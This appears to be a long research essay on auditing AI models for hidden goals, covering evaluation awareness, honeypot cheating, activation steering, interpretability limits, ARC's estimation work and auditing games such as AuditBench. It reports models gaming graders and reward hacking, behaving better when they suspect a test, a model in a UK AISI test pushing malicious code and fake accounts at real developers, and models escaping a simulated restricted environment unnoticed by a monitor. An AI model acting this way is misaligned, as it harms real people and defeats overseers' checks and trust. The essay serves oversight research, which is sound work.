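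Probes and other readings of a model's activations can pick up a suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't mention. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled episodes, although the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. But if the test prompts used to train a probe all have invented company names and unusually tidy files, the probe may learn to recognise those features instead of the model's suspicion. It would then give a false alarm on a real request that looked artificial, and miss a suspicion that arose for some other reason.

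Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2's internals counts only transcripts in which the model's suspicion that it was being tested seems to have shaped a choice, which is a stricter standard than awareness alone. cheema compares Mythos 5.2's rate of 43 percent with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The rise is fairly clear, but the link between suspicion and choice in each transcript is the judge's interpretation. Nobody removed the suspicion to see whether the choice would change.

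In the remaining method, researchers give the model the same task twice, changing only whether it looks like a test, and compare what it does. This measures the effect of looking like a test directly, without having to establish what the model believes, but it fails if the model already suspects that both versions are tests. It would then behave the same way in both, even if the suspicion was affecting everything it did.

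### Why awareness need not change behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, just as a driver already keeping to the limit can notice a speed camera without changing her speed. In model evaluations, cheema calls this property invariance. Under Anthropic's published guidance, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave consistently whether or not it suspects one. Test results can therefore be a fair sample of a model's behaviour even when the model often recognises that it is being tested.

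There is some evidence that one recent model behaves differently when it is tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting and easily detected way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
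|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths and hardly affected the older model. If Fable 5.2 had already been certain that it was in a test, the sentence should have made little difference, so the 34 percent probably includes many runs in which it wasn't sure. The sentence could also have worked as a reminder to behave well, without changing what the model believed about its situation. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried the sentence in only one environment.

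In another of peralice's comparisons, the newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated about 10 percent of the time across a set of honeypots, while Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 percent of the time. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, it exploited them. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the improvement is mostly limited to recognisable traps. If that is right, a developer who relied on honeypots would have greatly overestimated how much more honest the newer model was.

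### When a model thinks the people are simulated

People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. It could also behave worse, because there is less reason to hold back when no real person seems to be affected.

This possibility affects how to interpret AISI's testing incident of July 2026. The institute had given Mythos 5 a security exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created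 fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not sure afterwards how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model judged that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was "genuinely real". Yet it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

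In AISI's replays, the model often attacked even when it told the researchers that real people would be harmed. This counts against the defence that it mistakenly thought the people weren't real and would have stopped if it had known they were.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because a direct question may have raised a possibility that the model wasn't considering during the exercise. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the reasons it gave for thinking its targets were simulated were often invalid, which suggests it was sometimes justifying actions it would have taken anyway. They saw similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

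That recommendation is sensible, though it treats good and bad results differently. A model that attacks because it thinks the victims are fictional still has a dangerous disposition, because it can mistake real people for fictional ones. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If a model refrains because it thinks someone is watching, its restraint doesn't show what it would do unobserved.

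Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also mentioned being in a test more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Counting how often each model mentions a test can't resolve this, because training changed both the attack rate and the mentions at once. To resolve it, someone would have to change a model's awareness of the test while leaving the rest of the model alone.

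### Suppressing the representation of being in a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the suspicion may not be the cause. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of the runs in which it suspects a test and 3 percent of the runs in which it doesn't. Suspicion may have restrained it, but the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the crudest ones, in which the right action is easiest to see. In that case, the model would have behaved better in them even if it hadn't suspected a test.

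Interventions on the model's activations avoid this problem, because researchers can use the same scenarios with and without the suspicion. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting a direction associated with tests raised misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8 percent, is the clearest example so far. Some simple algebra shows what those two numbers imply together. If the model suspects a test in a fraction a of runs, misbehaves at a rate m₁ in those runs and at a rate m₀ in the others, then

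overall rate = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

Suppose that subtracting the direction only removed the suspicion, so that m₀ is 8 percent. If the model had originally suspected a test in half the runs, its expected misbehavior rate across all runs would have been at least 4 percent. The observed rate was zero, so under this assumption a must have been close to 1, meaning that the model suspected a test in nearly every run, whether or not it wrote about it.

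Two other explanations fit the numbers. The model may have been suspicious mainly in the scenarios that would otherwise have tempted it, in which case *a* could be much lower. Or the subtraction may have caused some of the misbehaviour, perhaps by making the model less cautious in general. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random directions of the same size, and by subtracting the test direction during tasks that the model already takes to be real. If its behaviour also got worse in those tasks, the direction must represent something besides suspicion of a test.

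Removing some of the directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail. Those directions may have controlled only what the model wrote about tests, so removing them may have left its suspicion in place. An auditor who tried only one of them could have made the opposite error and concluded that awareness of being tested had no effect.

Højmark and colleagues describe related work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat. This difference grew over training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Almost any damage to a network can lower its score, so the drop in reward is weak evidence by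 itself. But the drop and the growth of the representation during training together make it fairly likely that the model was using its knowledge of the grader to score well.

### What contrasting beliefs showed about o3

In their experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs by training it on invented documents, instead of steering its activations. They did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test. In one transcript they selected, a model faced with a conflict between its grader and its users sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward that.

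In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 broke its promise in either 87 or 9 percent of runs, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Much of the rest of the study concerned choices with no moral content, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text in a program. If a model changes its quotation marks to suit the grader, its views about honesty can't explain the change.

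A first attempt with documents about only one authority failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. An honest assistant could similarly infer what users probably want from what graders reward. So the researchers switched to documents in which the authorities want different things. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants single quotation marks and users want double, and another copy learned the reverse.

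They used four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law), which makes six pairs. With three choices of style and two directions for each, they trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3. The documents described only what each authority preferred, never an AI acting on it, so that the models couldn't just imitate what they had read. The score for each pair is

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

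where p₁ is how often the model uses a style when the first authority wants it and the second opposes it, and p₂ is how often it uses the style when their wishes are reversed. Logarithms of odds make it possible to compare habits that start at very different rates. On this scale, the gap in the promise experiment was about 0.7 for the early version of o3 and 4.2 for the late one.

Averaged over 14 programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training against all three of the other authorities. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. This is an important control because all the gaps should have grown if later versions were just better at absorbing documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and in the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main tasks. A second test of honesty, in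 which the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern as the promise task.

The method also measured larger shifts after training that should increase reward-seeking. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points, compared with 86 in a copy trained to cheat on its scoring. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the copy trained to cheat.

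People establish each other's motives in much the same way, without examining anyone's brain. If a shop assistant returns the correct change only on days when she believes the manager will count the till, her behaviour on those days shows that she responds to the expected check, and is poor evidence that she is honest. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as this kind of dependence, so for them a change in behaviour that follows a change in belief is the motive they set out to measure. A representationalist would add that some internal state connects the belief to the behaviour, but would have little reason to doubt the result.

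The method has made at least one apparent mistake. A model the researchers had trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks they used for checking. They think the model already leaned towards the grader before that training and learned its new preference poorly. That may be right, but an auditor who didn't know how the model had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those three sets.

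Højmark and colleagues suggest using contrasting beliefs to study tendencies that awareness of testing normally obscures. Researchers could use the same method to study the awareness itself. They could train one copy of a model on documents saying that a certain kind of office simulation is used only in tests, and another copy on documents saying that real companies run their business on it. Both copies would then do the same work in that simulation. A difference in their behavior would measure the effect of believing that it was a test, without researchers announcing a test in the prompt or altering the model's activations while it worked. The main difficulty would be making the belief affect behavior, since models trained on such documents sometimes fail to recall them during a task.

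### Realistic tests and records of real use

Someone who relies on behavioural evidence can respond by making tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or implausible results from simulated tools can reveal a test to the model, so both need to be realistic. This helps with careless tests, but the most convincing way to make a test look real is to connect it to real things, and AISI's incident shows that this is risky. Internet access was standard in AISI's security tests at the time but no longer is. Containing a test makes it safer for other people but also easier for the model to recognise.

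Realistic tests also miss situations that nobody thought to simulate. AISI found that two Claude models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier ones. It cautioned that this didn't prove the models would never undermine such research in practice, both because they might have behaved differently in a test and because AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Records of real use require no simulation and are the best evidence about ordinary behaviour, but they include only the misconduct that somebody notices. If monitors catch a fraction c of it, n conversations without an alarm rule out rates above roughly 3/(c·n), instead of the 3/n that would apply if they caught everything. With a million such conversations and monitors that catch half of all misconduct, the limit is 6 in a million. If they catch only 1 percent of concealed misconduct, the limit for that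 kind is 300 in a million. The fraction c is hardest to estimate for a model that hides what it is doing.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December article, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time in the weakest environment, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Because AISI requested the escapes and switched off the model's safeguards,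 these figures measure the model's ability to escape, not its inclination to do so. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

Even a perfect monitor would record few cases where a model could do something drastic, such as disabling the monitor, because ordinary work rarely gives it the chance. Developers can create that chance in a test, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. If they instead wait for the chance to arise in real use, a bad choice would do real harm.

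## Whether explanations of parts add up to a claim about the whole

Tests can't show what a model would do in situations nobody has tried, but someone with its weights and enough computing power could calculate it. No test in the regime can separate the rival hypotheses in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, but they can't both fit the weights, so a researcher who has the weights can in principle find out which is true.

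In practice the calculation is far too large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so researchers need a way to reach conclusions about all inputs without running each one. This can be easy for a tiny network, such as one that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its output is never negative, because neither term can be negative. Testing a million values of x without reading the formula would not prove this, since an untested value might still give a negative output.

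There may be no general method that works for large networks. Mike Winer is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on aligning AI. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), he notes that most cryptographers believe a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It would rewrite any program so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code beyond what the program does on each input. If someone rewrote a network's weights this way, reading them would be no more useful than running the network. Ordinary training presumably doesn't scramble weights so thoroughly, but nothing guarantees that it leaves them readable.

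Even a complete list of a model's replies would leave a problem of interpretation, because several goals could explain the same replies.

### Explanations that cover only some inputs

Most mechanistic explanations cover one prompt or one kind of task, but a whole model might be explained one region of inputs at a time, until every input is covered. This works for the smallest network discussed in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The network has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and scores their positions. The position of the smaller number should get the higher score.

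ARC's researchers found that the possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary from region to region. In four of the regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients should be exactly equal but differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. These mistakes make up about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ of all cases, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate the researchers measured.

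The six explanations add up to a claim about all pairs of numbers because together they cover every pair, as in a proof by cases. But the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so ARC doesn't think this approach would count as understanding a much deeper network. For a language model, nobody has a list of the regions, so researchers use the prompts they can think of.

An explanation's coverage also depends on how researchers test it. They often test a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average activity and checking that the model still does the task. If they average over examples of that task, a component that does the same thing in every example will keep doing it, so the circuit will seem to work without that component. For instance, if all the examples are in English, researchers could miss a component that registers the language. In *An Ambitious Vision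 for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) describes a stricter test that he and his colleagues at OpenAI used, which averages over the whole range of the model's training text.

Local explanations could also fail to reveal a goal that shows up only across cases. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one laptop for its battery and one phone for its camera, and the same company makes both. Each explanation might be accurate, but an auditor would have to compare many of them to notice a preference for that company. Comparing explanations is harder if they use different variables, which may be unavoidable. Pîslar and colleagues found that even a small model trained to add three numbers kept track of different quantities for different inputs.

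### What the explanations leave out

An auditor who finds a mechanism for a hidden goal needs to explain only that mechanism. To show that a model has no such mechanism, she has to explain the whole model, since the mechanism could be in any part she hasn't explained.

No existing method comes close to a complete explanation. When Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, its researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Gao reports that every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest measures that he and others in the field can devise. The methods do better on weaker measures, so they explain something.

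Even among the tiny networks ARC has studied, understanding a network quickly gets harder as its size grows. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy, and they worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One neuron, for example, tracks the largest positive number so far, leaving out the most recent. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the original network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't use what they had learned to predict that network's accuracy. They understood a good way to do the task without fully understanding how the original network does it.

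In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such small networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully. A leading language model has billions of times as many parameters.

A hidden goal might affect behaviour so rarely that even an excellent explanation would miss it. If an explanation correctly predicts a model's output on 99 percent of inputs, the goal could control the output on the remaining 1 percent. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests with no sign of the goal would give about the same limit, showing with 95 percent confidence that the goal affects at most about 1 percent of inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

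Checking every part and finding each one harmless would not help either. Winer points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, so a neuron-by-neuron search would clear even a deceptive model. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but they give off toxic gas when mixed. Winer therefore thinks that researchers need to divide a model into pieces that are simple and cannot combine to produce a bad outcome. One way to ensure this is to choose pieces that are statistically independent of each other.

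### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. They studied networks small enough that they could check a huge number of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for 1 followed by 0 and for 0 followed by 1.

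The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- They started with circuits. They listed every possible circuit, removed the rest of the network, and ran what was left. In 85 cases it still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
- They started with algorithms. They took two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that might carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 arrangements in which every swap had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

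Researchers who use causal abstraction swap activations to find out which algorithm a network uses. The result for algorithms is awkward for them because both algorithms passed this test.

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that started with algorithms. But training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. Language models are enormous but also learn many tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger in them. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

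Published explanations of networks have also conflicted. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams who studied the same model on the same mathematical task and gave explanations that both seemed valid but were inconsistent. *The Story So Far* (Astral Codex Ten) says that different teams mapping the features of the same AI reported different results.

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to know. If two explanations make the same predictions on every input, either is enough for someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

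But the XOR circuits agreed on inputs of 0 and 1 with a little random noise added. Two circuits that leave out different neurons might give different outputs if an input were 5, and a claim about everything a network would do covers such inputs. Researchers could run the whole network on 5 and reject any circuit that got it wrong, but they would again be testing one input at a time.

When there are several explanations, an auditor may also fail to remove a hidden goal, because another circuit could do the same job without the parts she removes.

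Stricter standards could exclude some of the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving anything out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations mainly by how simple they are, how hard they are to adjust to fit inconvenient data, and how well they predict new data. Simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. Predicting new data is the most relevant standard for a claim about untried situations, though nobody can check every situation.

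### From a mechanism to a goal

Researchers who had a single, complete explanation of a model would still have to decide whether any of it described a goal. ARC's early essay *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* discusses a similar problem with beliefs. An AI might predict that a smiling face will appear on a camera because it expects a person to stand in front of the camera, or because it expects someone to tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face.

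As a simplified example, ARC imagines finding a neuron that represents whether a person is there. To check this interpretation, researchers would see whether the neuron is active when they expect a person to be in front of the camera, and whether its activity leads the AI to predict a face. This requires knowing something about the AI's circumstances as well as how the neuron connects to others. They would also need cases where the camera shows a person but nobody is there, such as an empty room with a photograph of a person taped over the lens.

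Goals are harder to check because researchers have to know what a mechanism would bring about in many different situations. They usually find this out by running the model and observing its behaviour, so interpreting a mechanism depends on behavioural evidence, as does training a probe for goals.

A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) objected more broadly that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it works for, what they want and what happens as a result, so nobody can read it from the weights. Following an instruction literally may be helpful in one office and negligent in another, even if the model's computation is the same.

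This is a good objection to claims that a model is aligned, because those claims refer to what people intend. It is weaker against a claim that the model isn't secretly trying to copy its weights to another computer, since auditors can describe that outcome without working out what the model's users want. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about specific matters, such as whether a system concealed information.

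### Gao's case for complete understanding

Gao argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by having it print a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small clue, and the clues can be misleading. A programmer who uses a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would be most useful when it is hard to tell hypotheses apart by behaviour, as when researchers want to know whether a model is scheming.

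Like the critics of Google DeepMind's approach, he also thinks that understanding will stay useful for longer than methods that just seem to work.

Gao's evidence that progress is possible comes from circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit used over 1,500, and it left out another major part of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

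They did this by training new models to be easier to understand, forcing most of the connections in them to be zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the goal as models that think in simpler, more traceable steps. Training new models makes the comparison with 2022 less impressive, because auditors usually have to examine a model already trained in the ordinary way. Gao expects the method could extend to existing models, but calls this a guess. His nearer aim is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

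One commenter on Gao's post replied that complete understanding is unattainable, and that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in it could change the answer. The commenter had once hoped that less rigorous arguments would be enough, but became more doubtful because some components take over when others fail and some push against the model's final answer. They still want this research to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems.

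Gao says that full understanding might not be possible. His argument is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't support the claim that any current model is free of hidden goals. Many of the people best placed to do this work have turned to other projects. Google DeepMind announced its team's change of direction in the same week as Gao's post. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from a long-term attempt to decompose models fully towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, so developers need to monitor their activations now.

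### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC wants complete explanations too, but doesn't expect people to read them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A computer would use it to estimate

E[C(M(x))], averaged over inputs x drawn from D

Here D is a distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output on input x, and C is a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average is therefore the probability of a catastrophe across the whole distribution, including inputs nobody has run.

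In ARC's example, an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which is true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who waited for a catastrophe would need about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew this could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million.

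The estimate depends heavily on assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. This would be the case for a model that deliberately brought them about.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a program's average output over a billion possible inputs is 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of the first 100. Without a structural explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1, ARC's estimator would put the average at 100 in a billion, while most people would conclude that the program always outputs 1. ARC intends this caution for models that behave well on every input anyone tries.

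ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method with a suitable explanation can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Such a method could do better than sampling on, for example, a single neuron that computes max(0, 3x + 4y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables.

- The sum 3x + 4y also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5.
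- The average of max(0, z), when z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.
- To get within about 0.01 of this by sampling, someone would need roughly 85,000 random inputs.

In a deeper network, the sums in later layers no longer follow exact normal distributions, so ARC's algorithm also keeps track of the most important departures from them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports results for a simple kind of network with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. (It was often slower in practice because the researchers hadn't optimised it for real hardware.)

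The full paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also reports that the advantage was greater for rare events. With roughly the computation needed for N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30 percent. If N is one million, such an event happens once in 100 million inputs, and sampling would have only about a 1 percent chance of producing it.

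This is good evidence that someone can analyse weights to learn about behaviour too rare to observe. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no goal to find. Some of the departures that the algorithm ignores can become important through training, and ARC hasn't yet found a general way to identify which ones. AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with ARC to improve these methods, says they also break down as networks get deeper, and that methods for trained networks are "remarkably hard" to produce. ARC would regard even matching the accuracy of sampling on the network with 432 parameters as a major breakthrough.

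Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding a network's structure and using it in an estimate. Because finished weights may be unreadable, ARC plans to watch training and record new structure as it appears. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50 percent likely that finding such explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

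If the programme succeeded, it would avoid several problems with local explanations. Its estimates would cover a whole distribution of inputs, and it wouldn't matter if several explanations gave the same correct estimate. But explanations could still miss structure. For common events, researchers could compare an estimate with ordinary sampling, and a mismatch would show that the explanation was incomplete, but they couldn't do this for events too rare to sample.

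The programme would also replace questions about goals with questions about outcomes. Christiano says that the word "trying" would never appear in the results. Auditors would estimate how likely an incident was to look horribly wrong if they investigated it, and the estimate should rise sharply if the model began an attempt to take over. They might still miss an attempt so well hidden that no investigation would reveal it. Someone would also have to define which outcomes count as bad, a task Winer considers the most neglected part of ARC's work.

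### Whether local explanation is necessary or sufficient

Local explanations are not sufficient for a claim about a model's overall goals. Six local explanations were enough to show how a network compares two numbers because they covered every case. Nobody can cover every case for a language model, and an explanation that covers most cases could miss a goal that matters only in the others.

Explanations of parts are not strictly necessary either. Højmark and colleagues found good behavioural evidence that a version of o3 was seeking reward without explaining any circuit. ARC's estimates for random networks cover a whole distribution of inputs without describing what any neuron is for. So even someone who insists on evidence from a model's weights doesn't have to build it from local explanations that people can read.

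An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal needs some reason, beyond the test results, to think that the model will behave in untested situations as it did in tested ones. Explanations of the model's parts can help by making a particular suspicion more or less likely, or by suggesting a test that nobody had thought of. Auditors can find out how often such explanations help by searching models for goals that someone has planted.

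## What happens when auditors look for a goal that was planted

Researchers can't check whether an audit of an ordinary commercial model reached the right answer, because nobody knows for certain whether the model has a hidden goal. They therefore use auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a concealed goal or habit, and a second group, who don't know what it is, tries to find it. The organisers can vary what the auditors may use, such as conversation alone, the training data or the model's weights, and compare the results.

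### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known game comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden goal was to please reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters and score a model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with public weights. They followed the same three stages:

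- They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations.
- They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left five biases out of this stage.
- They trained it to resist attempts to make it confess.

The finished model also exploited the five biases that its training documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit. It therefore seems to have been pursuing whatever reward models score highly, not just repeating learned habits. When the researchers instead used the second stage to train the model simply to imitate high-scoring answers, it didn't generalise in this way. So whether a model ends up with something like a goal can depend on the training method, even when the documents are the same.

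Four teams investigated the original model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the goal.

A single losing team is weak evidence, and because the winners had two advantages at once, the game doesn't show which one mattered. The training data was also unusually helpful. It included documents that described the biases in plain English, so a team could discover the model's goal by searching for the right phrase. If a goal arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such description.

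Anthropic later used AI agents as the players so that it could repeat the game many times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to finding the goal. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate their ability.

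Auditors could have exposed the original model from its behaviour alone. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person passage about an assistant, 11.4 percent did, so 50 samples would probably have included several. These methods can work because researchers train a model to hide this information when it speaks as the assistant, and that training may not apply when it writes in another voice. But in the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after the third stage.

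Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside their model with a sparse autoencoder. They found a feature that was active when the model added a film recommendation, an odd decimal place or a country's population, and when it read the documents about biases. This suggests that the model had connected its habits internally, but the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers knew the goal when they noticed the feature, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the goal.

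### AuditBench and its 56 models

A game with one model can't show how well a method works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, need a particular setting. The researchers planted each behaviour with either invented documents that described it or sample conversations that displayed it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or, for a stronger effect, by also penalising confessions.

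An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

The three most successful tools used only the model's behaviour. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0 percent by having a second AI model write varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Having the model write the user's messages gave 53.2 percent, and supplying the first words of its answers gave 51.6 percent. None of these techniques helped when the agent had to write its own openings. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

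Five other tools read or changed the model's activations. Three of them read activations. These were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which shows the words a model seems likely to output, based on its middle layers), and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. On models whose goals were planted with documents and that had the weaker training against confessions, the five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on models whose goals were planted with conversations and that had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the agent did about 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without.

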